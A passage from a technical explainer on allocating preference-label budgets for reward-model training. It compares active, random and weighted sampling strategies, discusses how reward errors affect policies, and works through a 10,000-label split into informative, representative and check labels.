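| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as a reduction of around 40% in labels and computation. PILAF uses about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling to generate each pair. When the team collected new labels at every training step, PILAF again had the best combined objective, −6.42 compared with −7.11 for ordinary sampling.

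PILAF suits a changing target and aims directly at improving the policy. But the experiment used Skywork both to simulate choices, which followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and to supply the final scores. It therefore doesn't show how PILAF would perform with inconsistent or biased judges.

### Which reward errors lead to a bad policy?

A minimax design treats equal errors on two answers as equally harmful, but they can have very different effects on a policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors by how they affect training on the fitted reward. The familiar danger is that a bad answer scores higher than the best one, because training can then converge on the bad answer.

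A bad answer can also do harm without having the highest fitted reward. Suppose the current model's answers have an average fitted reward of 0, the best answer scores 3, and a bad answer scores 1. Training at first makes the bad answer more likely because it scores above average, and training can stall at that point, before the model reaches the best answer.

A developer therefore can't judge a reward model by its average accuracy alone. The biased-judge design by Du and colleagues partly allows for this by giving more weight to errors that would change the policy. A simpler safeguard is to have people compare the new policy's answers with the old policy's.

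### What each strategy needs

| Strategy | What it needs | Tried on preference data? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing in random comparisons | A pool that covers the current target | Partly, as random starts or on-policy pairs |
| Minimax allocation on embeddings | Stable features, a finite pool, a limit on model error | No published test seems to exist |
| Priors on extra terms | A list of likely missing features | No published test on language-model feedback seems to exist |
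| Weighted random selection | A known, nonzero chance of selecting every pair | Yes, for choosing between AI systems |
| Reserved check sample | Labels kept out of training, including some on new answers | Held-out labels are routine, but no study seems to optimise their share |

Mixing in random comparisons looks like the most practical strategy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proposes a related mixture, with half the labels on the current model's answers and half on a G-optimal design that the developer can compute before training. It proves that two rounds are enough however poor the original coverage, provided the assumed model is correct. The mixture requires a separate design calculation for every prompt, and the paper's experiments didn't test it.

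In a regression test that fitted a straight line to a cubic, Tang and colleagues found that their selection rule did worse than random selection when it weighted informativeness much more heavily than representativeness.

Minimax allocation may not be worth the effort. Suppose a developer has 36 features, 10,000 labels with near-even odds and a root-mean-square model error of 0.2 log odds. If the labels are spread evenly, the average variance is 36 × 4/10,000 = 0.014, and the squared model error is 0.04. Cutting the variance by a third would reduce the total error by about 0.005, but increasing the maximum bias B from 1 to 1.12 could add the same amount back. The minimax design would therefore be close to an even spread, which random sampling provides without any calculation. With 3,072 features, the variance would be about 1.2, so reducing it would matter far more.

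*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which targets questions at underspecified rewards, is probably the closest work on preferences to the strategy of adding extra terms. The extra terms in Du and colleagues' design describe the judge's bias, not missing parts of the reward. Adding a squared length term takes little effort, so a developer could now try adding such terms for a few suspected effects.

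Weighted random selection has the best direct evidence. Roy and colleagues ran simulations that began with 100 random comparisons, and also tested their method on three datasets for evaluating language models. They report that it needed fewer comparisons than uniform sampling to identify the best systems, which is an easier problem than scoring new written answers.

### An example with 10,000 labels

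Suppose a developer has 36 features and buys the labels in four rounds, generating new answers before each one. A reasonable starting point would be:

| Part | Labels | How to choose the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 4,000 | Random draws from a D-optimal design on the current features |
| Representative | 4,000 | Random pairs of the current model's answers |
| Check | 2,000 | 1,000 on suspected errors and 1,000 comparing each new policy with the last |

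**Informative labels** measure rare differences between answers. If the model is right and the features and pool stay the same, 4,000 of them limit the standard error of any predicted score gap in the pool to about 0.19 log odds near even odds. With 4,000 random labels, a feature that differs in only one comparison in 1,000 would get about four labels, so its standard error would be around 1. Retraining the features makes 0.19 only a rough guide. The developer should also limit the number of labels per pair, and generate more pairs of the same kind when the design requires them.

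**Representative labels** keep the fit tied to the current target. They make up half of the training labels, so no importance weight within a round can exceed 2. By Azriel's approximation, the weighted fit is then no noisier than a fit to the representative labels alone. If representative labels made up only a fifth of the training labels, weights could reach 5.

The weights can also waste most of the informative labels, as in the straight-line example, so it makes sense to fit the reward both with and without the weights. If the model is right, the two fits should differ only by noise, so a clear difference suggests that the model is wrong.

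The 4,000 representative labels have a 98% chance of including a kind of comparison that makes up one in 1,000 of the pool. But only 1,000 come from the last round, so an equally rare problem that appears only in that round has a 37% chance of being missed. If the original model is weak, the first round should also include answers from other models.

**Check labels** stay out of training. The developer could use 100 of them to test each of ten suspected problems, such as a preference for apologies or for long answers. Each test has about a 50% chance of detecting an average error of 10 percentage points. Even if nothing is wrong, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten tests will give a false alarm at the 5% significance level, so a positive result needs a follow-up.

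The other 1,000 labels allow 250 comparisons between the old and new policies after each round. The standard error is about 3 percentage points, small enough to reveal a clear decline but not a slight one. More careful judges should label these comparisons, because judges who share the original bias would approve the same bad answers.

Holding back 2,000 of 10,000 labels probably reduces the gain only slightly. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, training on the remaining 8,000 lowers the limit on the achievable gain by about 1% if p is 1, and by 4% if p is 1 in 1,000.

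The sampling errors and the limit on the weights follow from statistical theory under the stated assumptions. The 40-40-20 split, the four rounds and the ten tests are judgements. A developer with thousands of features and few labels should probably spend more of the budget on informative comparisons, while one with a few dozen features and signs of model error should probably spend more on representative ones. If a check after the first round shows that judges dislike very long answers, the developer can use about 300 labels from the next informative batch to estimate a squared length term.
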